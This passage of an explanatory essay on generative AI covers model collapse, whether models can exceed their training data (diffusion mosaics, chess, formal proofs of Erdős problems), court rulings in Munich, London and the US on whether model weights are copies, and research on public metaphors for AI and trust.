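So the share of "she" will typically end up less than 4 percentage points from 70%, however many rounds follow. Keeping the original data largely prevents this kind of collapse, but developers need to have that data and, if they keep collecting from the web, to find enough new human writing about new subjects.

The reply is weaker when the models' output is already distorted. If each model trains only on the output of the last, at a temperature of 0.5, the share of "she" rises from 70% to 84% in one round, 97% in two and 99.9% in three. Keeping the original sentences as half of the training data in every round stops the share from approaching 100%, but it still settles at about 83% in the training data.

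## Whether outputs can go beyond the data

A model that distorts its data produces something different from them, but not necessarily an advance on them. People who argue over whether outputs can "go beyond" the data often mean different things by the phrase. The easiest thing to produce is a new string of words. A new combination joins familiar parts in a way that the data don't, as in Chiang's example of a description of losing a sock in the style of the Declaration of Independence. A model might also perform a task better than anyone whose work it learned from, as a pupil may come to beat all her teachers at chess. In the most demanding sense, a model produces a result that nobody knew before.

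It is easy to mistake a known result for a new one. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that the company's GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. A result can also be new to the model but already known to some people. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes a test on ten research problems that their authors had already solved.

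### New pictures from an imperfect fit

Image generators regularly make new combinations, although a diffusion model that met its training goal perfectly would only return its training images. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain why a perfect model would do this and how real models miss the goal in a way that lets them produce new images.

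To remove noise as well as possible, a diffusion model has to estimate which training image the noisy picture came from. Suppose the noising process has shrunk every image by a factor $s$ and added noise of variance $v$. The probability that a noisy picture $x$ came from the training image $y$ is then

$$W(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{-\lVert x-sy\rVert^2/2v}}{\sum_{y'}e^{-\lVert x-sy'\rVert^2/2v}}$$

where the sum runs over all the training images. At each step, the ideal generator pulls the picture towards every shrunken training image in proportion to these probabilities. Say the picture's squared distance is 10 from one of them and 12 from the only other. The nearer image gets 88% of the weight when $v$ is 0.5 and more than 99.99% when $v$ is 0.1. The pull also brings the picture closer to the favoured image, which raises that image's weight again, so the process ends in an exact copy. Any originality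 must come from a failure to reach the goal.

Kamb and Ganguli trace the failure to two limits of convolutional networks, a common design for processing images. Such a network computes each pixel from a small patch of the picture around it and applies the same rule at every position. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible generator under both limits. It uses the same formula, except that $x$ is now the patch around one pixel and $y$ ranges over every patch of that size in the training images. Each patch therefore moves toward a training patch, as the whole picture did before. The patches around neighbouring pixels mostly overlap, so those pixels have to be consistent with each other, but distant pixels can follow different training images. The result is a mosaic of training patches that fit together locally.

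Their simplest example has a training set of two pictures, one all black and one all white. The ideal generator can return only those two. With patches of three by three pixels, the limited generator can return any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. This excludes a single black dot on white but allows stripes two or more pixels wide. For a picture 32 pixels wide whose left and right edges join up, vertical stripes alone give nearly 4.9 million such pictures.

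To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their formula and to trained networks of two designs, ResNet and UNet, and compared the finished pictures. The formula needs no training, but they had to match its patch size to that of the networks, which use large patches early in the process and small ones late. In this comparison, a score of 1 would mean the formula predicted every pixel.

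| Training pictures | Median $r^2$, ResNet | Median $r^2$, UNet |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Clothing | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Small photographs of objects and animals | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.96 | 0.90 |

A version of the formula that keeps each patch in its original position best matched the UNet's faces, possibly because eyes and mouths appear in much the same place in every photograph.

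The formula also predicts the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on images of clothing sometimes generated trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formula produced the same errors from the same noise. Late in the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the image turns into a leg without any information about how many legs are elsewhere.

These networks were small and their pictures tiny. Many generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect each other. On 100 images from one such network, the formula scored 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal generator that only copies. The network often seemed to form a coherent object from the mosaic that the formula predicted, and nobody has an equally exact theory of how attention does this. For the simple networks, Bender's phrase about stitching is nearly right, with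 patches in place of words, but "haphazardly" is wrong even there because the patches have to fit.

### Better than every player in the data

A model trained to imitate people can also outperform everyone it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They prove that low-temperature sampling can have this effect.

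Suppose that in some position 40% of weak players find the best move, and the rest are spread evenly over six different blunders. A model that learns these proportions and samples from them will also find the best move 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature makes it find the best move more often, because that is the most common choice. If instead 50% of the players fall into the same trap, 40% find the best move and 10% play something else, lowering the temperature makes the model fall into the trap more often.

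| Decoding | Best move when errors are scattered (%) | Best move when errors are shared (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 40 | 40 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 73 | 38 |
| Temperature 0.2 | 99 | 25 |
| Greedy | 100 | 0 |

The sharpening that raised "she" from 70% to 84% removes blunders here, because it works like a vote among the players in each position. If their errors are independent, the errors cancel out and the model can beat every one of them. Sharpening fails when most of them make the same mistake, as with the TruthfulQA questions whose most common answers online are false. It also fails when only the strongest player in the data would see the best move, since a low temperature makes all rare moves less likely, including brilliant ones.

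### Learning with a checker

Trial and error can find a move that no player has considered, which a vote among players can't, provided there is a reliable way to tell which trials worked. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to the Go program AlphaGo, started from random play and learned from no human games. At each position it searched ahead, which gave better moves than its network would have picked alone. The network then learned to imitate the search and to predict the winner, and the improved network made the next search stronger. AlphaGo Zero eventually beat the versions that had learned from human games. Its play wasn't limited by human judgement because the rules of Go determined who had won.

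Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) use a language model to apply the idea to mathematics and computing. The model receives some of the best programs so far and writes variations on them. An evaluator runs and scores each new program and keeps the good ones for the next round. FunSearch found a larger set of points with no three in a line than any previously known for an eight-dimensional puzzle. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with one fewer multiplication than a 1969 method. In both systems, the language model's weights stay fixed and the improvements accumulate in the collection of programs.

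Reinforcement learning stores the progress in a model's weights. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes an early case in which a network learned to write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The network solved various school olympiad problems, including two adapted from the international competition.

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training adds ability to a language model or brings out what pretraining left there. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, gave models before and after such training many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models solved more of the problems when both had a large number. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each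 attempt, it solves it at least once in $k$ attempts with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

In a hypothetical example, a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems. Training raises this to 50% on 80 of them and lowers it to zero on the other 20, because the model stops trying the approach they need. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves one on average and the trained model 40. With a thousand attempts per problem, the base model solves practically all 100 and the trained model 80. On this reading, training taught the model nothing new, but made it far more reliable and slightly reduced the range of problems it can solve.

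One reply is that wrong reasoning can still lead to the right final number, so a base model given a thousand attempts gets credit for lucky guesses. When Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted only attempts with sound reasoning, the trained models kept an advantage. Researchers at Nvidia reported in *ProRL* (2025) that longer training on more varied tasks produced solutions to problems that the base model failed on every attempt. Whether a trained model can solve problems that its base model cannot therefore seems to depend on how long developers train it and on which tasks.

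Part of the dispute is about what counts as having an ability. A model that gives every token some probability will eventually write any proof by chance. A success rate of one in a hundred is a weak ability, but one in $10^{30}$ is no ability. Training that raised the rate from one in $10^{30}$ to reliable success would have added an ability by any useful standard. AlphaGo Zero shows that reinforcement learning can do this in principle, since it had no abilities from pretraining to draw on.

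### Sixty-eight open problems

For a long time, the best-known mathematical results from language models came from AI companies, which disclosed little about how many problems they had tried. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a fairer test. Of the Erdős problems still open in August 2026, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he considered significant and difficult. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. The models had an offline library of mathematics papers but no internet access.

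OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. It disproved one conjecture with a counterexample and proved another, at costs of $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and varying set-ups, which don't count towards the score. Those attempts brought the total cost of its five solutions to over $220,000. Most of the other problems remained unsolved after two to five attempts each.

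The score probably understates the models' mathematical ability, because formal proofs can be much longer than ordinary ones. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another Erdős conjecture, about distances between points in the plane, with an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem that the 18-page proof could cite.

Nobody knew a solution to any of the 68 problems when Epoch AI set the test, so retrieval can't explain the two successes. The score was 3%, so such successes were uncommon at that price in September 2026.

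### Seven hundred manuscripts

The evidence changed the next month, though much of the new material is still unchecked. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results from an unnamed internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and published the results it judged significant, but not the prompts. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports the company's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

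Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. It revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that Lean hasn't checked. The independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release have not endorsed the findings.

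Bloom's list is again the best independent measure. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them through OpenAI's release. The list also counts solutions by people, and Epoch AI's own runs produced only a few of the solutions.

A Lean proof guarantees that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but somebody still has to confirm that the statement is the one mathematicians care about. In September OpenAI published a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found different arguments in the Lean code and the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem allege that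 OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas, which the company denies. Checking the proof can't resolve that dispute, because a proof is equally valid whoever thought of it. Lin warns that copying the structure of an argument without credit may be a more pressing risk than copying its words, and a search for matching text would miss copied structure.

Further claims followed on 26 October, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the reviewers include two of the people who proposed the hypothesis, and that they don't want their participation taken as certification. OpenAI also claimed progress on a famous problem in mathematical physics, but it is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee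 of physicists examines it, so outsiders can't yet assess the claim.

Some of the papers are also close to unreadable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician quotes a senior colleague who said that, as a journal editor, he would have put one "straight into the bin". If Lean accepts a proof that no person can follow, people learn that the statement is true but not yet why.

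### Whether the checker supplies the novelty

Someone who thinks models only recombine what people wrote can reply that the discovery comes from the checker. On this view, the model generates combinations more or less blindly, and the checker picks out the rare one that works. The reply has some force for FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, whose results depend heavily on repeated selection.

This argument is weaker for long proofs. A checker that picks one success from a million attempts contributes about 20 bits of information, since $\log_2 10^6\approx 20$. Ten pages of text take about 20,000 bits at the rate Chinchilla compressed Wikipedia. The actual gap is smaller, because many wordings express the same proof and Lean returns error messages as well as verdicts. Still, the model has to come up with most of the proof before the checker can test it.

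Epoch AI's comparison is more direct evidence. All five models had the same checker, tools and budget, but Astra solved two problems in the benchmark run and the other four models solved none. Astra's result is unlikely to be luck, because across all its attempts it solved one problem six times out of six and the other four times out of four, always for less than $300. A model of equal ability would very likely have solved both in the benchmark run, so the checker can't explain the difference between the models, at least on these problems.

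The reply is stronger as a claim about training. If developers trained a model on thousands of checked answers, it may have learned some of its methods from the checker rather than from any human author. But in that case the weights contain something nobody wrote down, which the reply was meant to deny. Yue and his critics are in effect arguing about how much of this unwritten material the weights contain.

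None of this affects Bender's modest claim, which isn't about performance. Defenders of the strong parrot claim can still call the proofs recombinations of known techniques. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI believes that the models have moved from recombining knowledge to producing new mathematics, but The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* notes that it is still an open question whether scientific progress is ever more than clever recombination and some reasoning. If it isn't, calling the proofs recombinations doesn't distinguish the models from mathematicians.

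Vallor's claim that an AI mirror can reflect only the past holds for a hiring program, but not for a system that succeeds by satisfying a proof checker. Chiang's comparison of a model to a blurred copy has a similar problem, because even a perfectly sharp copy would not contain a proof that the original lacked. The simulation view can explain why a model writes like a mathematician. But if no human author knew the answer, predicting human authors is not enough, and the model also needs search or training on checked results.

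The solved Erdős problems are a better example of what Yiu and colleagues call innovation, as opposed to transmission, than a puzzle about teapots. Farrell and colleagues' broader point about culture still holds, because people posed the problems on Bloom's list, wrote the papers in the offline library and decide which results are worth having. But posing problems may not remain a human task. According to Infobae, several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions in OpenAI's release were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they suspect the model chose them.

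The view that models learn underlying rules has the most support, but mainly in fields where success is easy to check. Results in mathematics, programming and board games can be checked without relying on what most people have said. In history, ethics and most medical advice, where this isn't possible, a model still depends mainly on the judgement of the people who wrote its training data and rated its outputs, including the mistakes they share.

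## How courts have decided whether a model is a copy

Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI, most of them about training on copyrighted works. Some claims concern the trained model, and these require a judge to give a yes-or-no answer about what the model contains. If a model's weights are legally a copy of a novel, making the model infringes the novelist's copyright, and so does every later download, even if no user ever extracts a sentence of the novel. Developers would then need a defence for the model itself as well as for its training and output.

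### Collages and statistics

In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a group of artists called the image generator Stable Diffusion a collage tool. The comparison suits their case because a collage contains pieces of other people's work. GenLaw's *Metaphors*, a web page from a series of workshops on generative AI and law, explains that the comparison is misleading because a person making a collage cuts up and joins existing works, whereas a generator doesn't access its training pictures when it makes a new one. Any resemblance comes from what the weights encode about those pictures. The small networks that Kamb and Ganguli studied do produce a sort of mosaic of training patches, but they too generate it without access to the training pictures, using only their weights.

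In 2023 the court dismissed the artists' claim that the model was an infringing derivative work. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by authors over the Llama models, called a similar claim "nonsensical". Under US law, a derivative work infringes only if it is substantially similar to the original, and a model's weights bear little resemblance to a painting or a novel.

The artists' amended complaint also describes the model in terms of compression, quoting Stability AI's former head on squeezing 2 billion images into a few gigabytes. This supports the artists' case better than the collage comparison does, since a compressed photograph is still a copy. But a few gigabytes can't hold most of those images.

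Developers have told the US Copyright Office that their models hold no copies of the training data. OpenAI repeated this in April 2026, saying that models learn statistical relationships and store no copies that someone could simply retrieve (Deutschlandfunk, *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten*, 2026). The Copyright Office considers anything contained in a model's weights a fixed copy, because the weights themselves are fixed in a tangible medium. Lemley and Cooper object that it cites no case for this. The Office's view also leaves open which works the weights contain, which is usually what the parties dispute.

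### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA alleged that ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics verbatim in response to simple requests. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court largely ruled for GEMA.

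According to BananaIP's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability*, OpenAI argued that a model produces only probabilities. The text a user sees also depends on the prompt and on random choices during decoding. This describes language models accurately but proves little about these lyrics. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the tokens of the memorised text had very high probabilities, often close to 100%. If each of the 100 tokens in a verse has a probability of 99.9%, plain sampling will produce the whole verse about nine times out of ten.

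The Munich court inferred memorisation by comparing the original lyrics with ChatGPT's answers. It concluded that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in the wording of the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. It held that OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics twice, once in the model and again in the answers.

OpenAI also relied on an exception in German law that permits copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of texts for patterns and other information. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the court applied the exception to assembling the training data but not to the training. The court reasoned that memorised lyrics serve no further analysis and remain in the model. This distinction seems sensible, because a program can learn how songs rhyme without keeping the words of any one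 song.

OpenAI has appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Munich. A related question about outputs has reached the European Union's highest court. In November 2026, an adviser to that court suggested that Google could be liable for infringing responses from its Gemini chatbot, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

### Photographs in London

A week before the Munich ruling, the English High Court decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, which licenses photographs, first sued over both the training of Stable Diffusion and the pictures it generated. Mondaq's guide *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty dropped the training claim after witnesses testified that all the training took place on servers outside the UK. Getty says it dropped the claim about generated pictures because Stability AI had agreed to block the relevant prompts.

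Getty's remaining argument was about importing. English law forbids importing an infringing copy into the UK, including an article whose making would have infringed copyright if it had happened there. Getty argued that the weights met this definition because Stability AI had copied the photographs while making the weights. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that offering the weights for download in the UK counted as importing them, but ruled that they were not an infringing copy.

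In reasons quoted by Wiggin (2025), the judge in Getty's case wrote that training on its photographs had altered the weights, but that the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works". She described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". A week later, a Munich court rejected much the same argument from OpenAI.

Smith found for Getty on one narrow trade mark point because early versions of Stable Diffusion had sometimes generated pictures with Getty's watermark (Mondaq, *Getty Images v. Stability AI*). The watermark is a small example of uneven memorisation, because it appears on a great many of Getty's pictures. A model can generate the watermark without containing any of the photographs.

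### Why the two courts disagreed

The two rulings seem to differ mostly because of the evidence. GEMA compared ChatGPT's answers with the lyrics, and the court concluded from the match that the model contained them. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty didn't claim Stable Diffusion stored its works, so Justice Smith didn't have to consider a model that had been shown to reproduce a protected photograph.

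The two courts also faced different legal questions. Getty relied on a definition that depends on how an article was made, and hoped to win without showing that the model still contained its photographs. Smith called this argument "entirely misconceived". The Munich court had the simpler question of whether OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics. If Getty had presented pictures extracted from the weights, Smith could not have used the same reasoning to say that the model stored none of Getty's works, though she might still have ruled against Getty for another reason.

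Image and music generators raise the same question as language models. Image generators can memorise too, as researchers showed by extracting training images from Stable Diffusion. In July 2026 the same chamber of the Munich court extended its approach to music, in a case that GEMA brought against the music generator Suno over six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO* reports that GEMA had entered each song's lyrics, title and style but nothing about its melody, harmony or rhythm. Suno replied that its weights held only general patterns, and that detailed prompts had steered the generator towards the originals. Lyrics limit a tune, since the notes have to fit the syllables, but many different tunes would fit the words of "Forever Young". The court again found copies in the model as well as in the outputs. The same chamber decided both cases, so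 the second ruling doesn't show that other German courts would agree.

The English ruling may also be overturned. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, and the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The court can't decide whether training in the UK would infringe copyright, or whether Stable Diffusion's pictures do, because Getty dropped those claims.

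### A reader who learns to write

American judges have ruled mainly on training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge William Alsup held that training language models on copyrighted books was fair use, an exception that allows some unauthorised copying depending on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. He compared the models to a reader who studies books to write something different. He said the authors who sued might as well have complained that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books.

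Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, largely because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. But he rejected the comparison between training a model and teaching children to write, reasoning that teaching children doesn't create a product that one person can use to generate countless competing works.

In Bartz v. Anthropic, the plaintiffs argued that Anthropic's models had kept compressed copies of their books. Judge Alsup assumed this was true for the purposes of his ruling, without deciding it. The plaintiffs didn't allege that any user had received infringing text, so he didn't rule on infringing outputs. He treated Anthropic's building of a library of pirated books as a separate use, which his ruling on training didn't excuse.

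US law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed. A disk with a poem saved on it is a copy of the poem, but nobody would call a person who has memorised the poem a copy. Comparing a model to a human reader therefore can't settle whether the model is a copy, because the comparison already assumes that the model's weights are more like the person's memory than like the disk.

Lemley and Cooper say that no US court has yet ruled on whether a model is a copy. The question could come up in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling a group of suits against OpenAI. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) note in *The Files Are in the Computer* that the New York Times alleges that OpenAI's models have memorised its articles. The newspaper has asked the court to order the destruction of all models that incorporate its work. In 2025 Stein refused to dismiss claims that some outputs were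 substantially similar to the plaintiffs' works. In October 2026 he was considering the defendants' motions to decide the case without a trial. The Copyright Alliance, which supports copyright owners, urges him in a brief to reject their fair use defence.

### Copies that appear only sometimes

Lemley and Cooper try to predict how an American court would rule. Under the Copyright Act of 1976, a work is fixed if its embodiment is "sufficiently permanent or stable to permit it to be perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated". The embodiment must also be made "by or under the authority of the author". Read literally, this means a pirated book isn't a copy. Judges have always ignored that problem, but Lemley and Cooper conclude that the wording alone can't settle a hard case.

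A copy can be in any format. A film stored as ones and zeros is a copy of the film, and a lossy image file is at least a partial copy of the picture. But these files give the same result every time someone opens them. A model's weights hold probabilities, and the same prompt may produce a memorised passage on one attempt and something else on the next.

Lemley and Cooper compare language models with older software to judge whether a model contains a copy of a work. Microsoft Word can produce *Hamlet*, but only if the user types it in, so nobody would say that Word contains the play. The video game *No Man's Sky* generates each planet when a player arrives there, and Lemley and Cooper expect that a court would not treat the unvisited planets as already stored in the game. They think a court would probably find a copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in the weights of Llama 3.1 70B,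 which can generate nearly all of the book. They think it would probably not find a copy of *Sandman Slim*, which they couldn't extract after thousands of attempts.

The hard cases are works that take hundreds or thousands of attempts to extract. If a passage appears once in 1,000 attempts, the other 999 produce texts that nobody would describe as stored in the model beforehand. Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that a court would also treat the one success as generated on the spot from stored ingredients. They therefore predict that a court would find a copy in the model only if someone can extract the work fairly easily.

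The comparison with Word gives a reason to doubt this. Word doesn't contain a copy of *Hamlet* because the user has to supply the whole text. Picking one attempt out of 1,000 supplies only about 10 bits of information. A continuation of 50 tokens would take more than 100 bits at the rate Chinchilla compressed Wikipedia, so about nine tenths of the information still comes from the model. Lemley and Cooper acknowledge that the memorised passage may be far more probable than any of the other 999 texts. In that case, a decoding method that searches for the most probable text may return it every time, and whether the model contains a copy would depend on which method someone used to read the same weights. But a user who doesn't already have the book can't tell which of the 1,000 attempts is right.

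Others deny that extraction proves the weights contain a copy. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) compares extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. The scan contains information about what a person saw, but a separate program has to infer the picture. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction uses no separate program, because the model being tested generates the text itself. This is a good reply in the case of *Harry Potter*, since the decoding method contains no information about the novel and the prompt contains hardly any.

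### Why the likely rule is unsatisfying

Lemley and Cooper don't like the rule they predict. Whether a model was a copy would vary from book to book, and could appear to change when somebody published a better extraction method, even though the weights had stayed the same. Developers could hardly check in advance, since testing about 0.1% of the books in the Books3 collection on Llama models took more than a year of GPU time. They also have no reliable way to remove a book from a trained model, so a court might order them to destroy the whole model over a few memorised works. The variation between books also makes it hard for authors to sue as a group, and Cooper and colleagues consider class actions ill-suited to claims about memorisation.

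The rule would also be harder on developers who publish their weights, because every download would make another copy. Filtering provides at least one reason to treat them differently. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can filter out memorised text, though imperfectly, while anyone who downloads the weights can run them without a filter. Lemley and Cooper, however, see no good reason for the difference in treatment.

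Even a model that contains a copy might be lawful. A court could extend fair use from training to the model, or decide that a copy which users can't practically reach is too trivial to count. Lemley and Cooper would prefer a rule based only on whether a model generates infringing output. They suggest deleting "reproduced" from the Act's definition, but fear that lobbying could make the law worse if Congress reopened it.

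Lemley discloses that he has represented defendants in cases including *Andersen*, *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, and that he had no clients as of July 2026. The rule he and Cooper prefer would help such defendants, but their reading of current law would not help the developer of a model that can reproduce the text of *Harry Potter*. Their preferred rule would probably not have changed who won in Munich or London, because in the Munich case ChatGPT gave users the lyrics, and in the London case Getty dropped its claim about Stable Diffusion's pictures before the judge ruled.

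## How these descriptions affect public and expert understanding

Lawyers argue over whether training a model resembles teaching schoolchildren to write because they expect the comparison to influence the judge. Many people who write about AI similarly assume that the public will trust an "assistant" more than a "parrot". Surveys can establish which descriptions people hold and whether those people also trust AI more or use it more, but not whether a description changes anyone's mind. To test that, researchers have to randomly assign people different descriptions and compare the groups' judgements.

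### What people compare AI to

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked nearly 13,000 Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works. They recruited about 1,000 people through the survey site Prolific in each of 12 months over the 16-month period from May 2023 to August 2024. The sample closely matched the US population in age, gender, education and ethnicity. After the researchers removed unusable answers, including 276 that appeared to be generated by ChatGPT, 11,790 metaphors remained. A program grouped these by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups into 20 broad types.

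The most common comparisons were with a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Two of the descriptions that researchers argue about, the library (5%) and the mirror (4%), also appear on the list. The parrot is not on the list, but the mirror group included anything that imitates people, and one participant described a computer that predicts the next word and understands nothing. Only 57 people, or 0.5%, compared AI to a thief.

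Most of these answers describe what AI is like to use, although the question was about how it works. The teenagers in *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students* also described the experience of using it. One compared generative AI to a psychologist because it analyses what people tell it, and another to a friend who is always there. Neither comparison implies any view about training data.

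Lin cites focus groups by Li, Kim and Lou (2026) on laypeople's folk theories of chatbots, the informal explanations people use to make sense of a technology. These theories shaped how the participants dealt with chatbots, though focus groups are a poor way to find out how common such theories are. Other user studies that Lin cites found that people confuse generating an answer with searching for one, and misunderstand what a product remembers. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks everything up has little reason to suspect that it made up a reference.

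Cheng and colleagues also tracked how the metaphors changed. To score how human AI sounds in a metaphor, they used a language model to compare the probabilities of different pronouns in the same place:

$$A=\log\frac{P(\text{he})+P(\text{she})}{P(\text{it})}$$

For "AI is a teacher", the model assigns a higher probability to "he is a teacher" than to "it is a teacher", so the score is positive and the metaphor counts as human-like. To score warmth and competence, the researchers measured how close each metaphor was to lists of words that people associate with these qualities, much as Caliskan and colleagues measured whether words for flowers were close to pleasant words.

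Over the period, human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. The scores are rough, since the method rated "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" as warm. But a simple count of the metaphors shows a similar trend, with comparisons to a teacher, a friend or an assistant becoming more common and comparisons to a computer, a search engine or a mirror becoming less common.

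### Whether metaphors go with trust

The survey also measured trust in AI and willingness to use it. Together, the month of the survey, participants' demographics and how often they used AI tools accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors raised this to 15%, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it to 21%. The same additions raised the figure for willingness to use AI from 10% to 18%. People who compared AI to a brain or a god trusted it more than others did, and people who compared it to a thief trusted it less.

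These findings are all correlational. Someone who drafts emails with a chatbot every day may call it an assistant because of that experience. Someone who dislikes technology companies may both distrust AI and call it a thief. Participants also gave their metaphor before they answered the questions about trust, so calling AI a thief may have influenced their later answers. Cheng and colleagues say that their data don't support causal conclusions, but advise designers to take care with figurative language because it may affect how people behave. Lin goes further and cites this research as showing that public metaphors are "consequential for trust and adoption".

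The differences between groups are also evidence against a simple link between human-like metaphors and trust. Women and non-binary people gave more human-like metaphors than men did, but women trusted AI less. Older people also gave more human-like metaphors than younger people, and they trusted AI more. Warmth and competence predicted trust better than human-likeness did, which makes sense because humans are not always trustworthy.

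### Whether changing the description changes judgement

The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy are about crime. The psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read a short report that described crime in a city as either a beast or a virus. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, those who read the virus version were more likely to favour rehabilitation over punishment.

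Later results were weaker. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers ran four follow-up experiments and added a version of the report without the metaphor. They found no effect of the metaphor. Reading any version made people favour tougher enforcement. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on crime had shifted since their original study, and they found an effect again with updated materials. The effect probably exists under some conditions, but it is too fragile to support confident claims about AI.

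In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested wording about AI directly. They gave Americans seven or eight pages of excerpts from articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that choose what to show people on sites such as Netflix. Some read a version with human-like wording, and others read the same content in more mechanical terms. For example, the first version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the second said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

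Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. The analysis used Bayes factors:

$$\mathrm{BF}=\frac{P(\text{results}\mid\text{the wording has an effect})}{P(\text{results}\mid\text{it has no effect})}$$

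A factor of 10 means the results are ten times as probable if there is an effect as if there is none, and a factor of 1/10 means the reverse. This lets researchers distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence.

Among the 718 people who read these texts and passed a comprehension test, 12 of the 13 measures gave evidence against a difference between the two wordings, and the other was inconclusive. For language models alone, seven measures gave evidence against a difference, five were inconclusive, and one gave weak evidence that the wording affected whether people expect AI to match human teachers.

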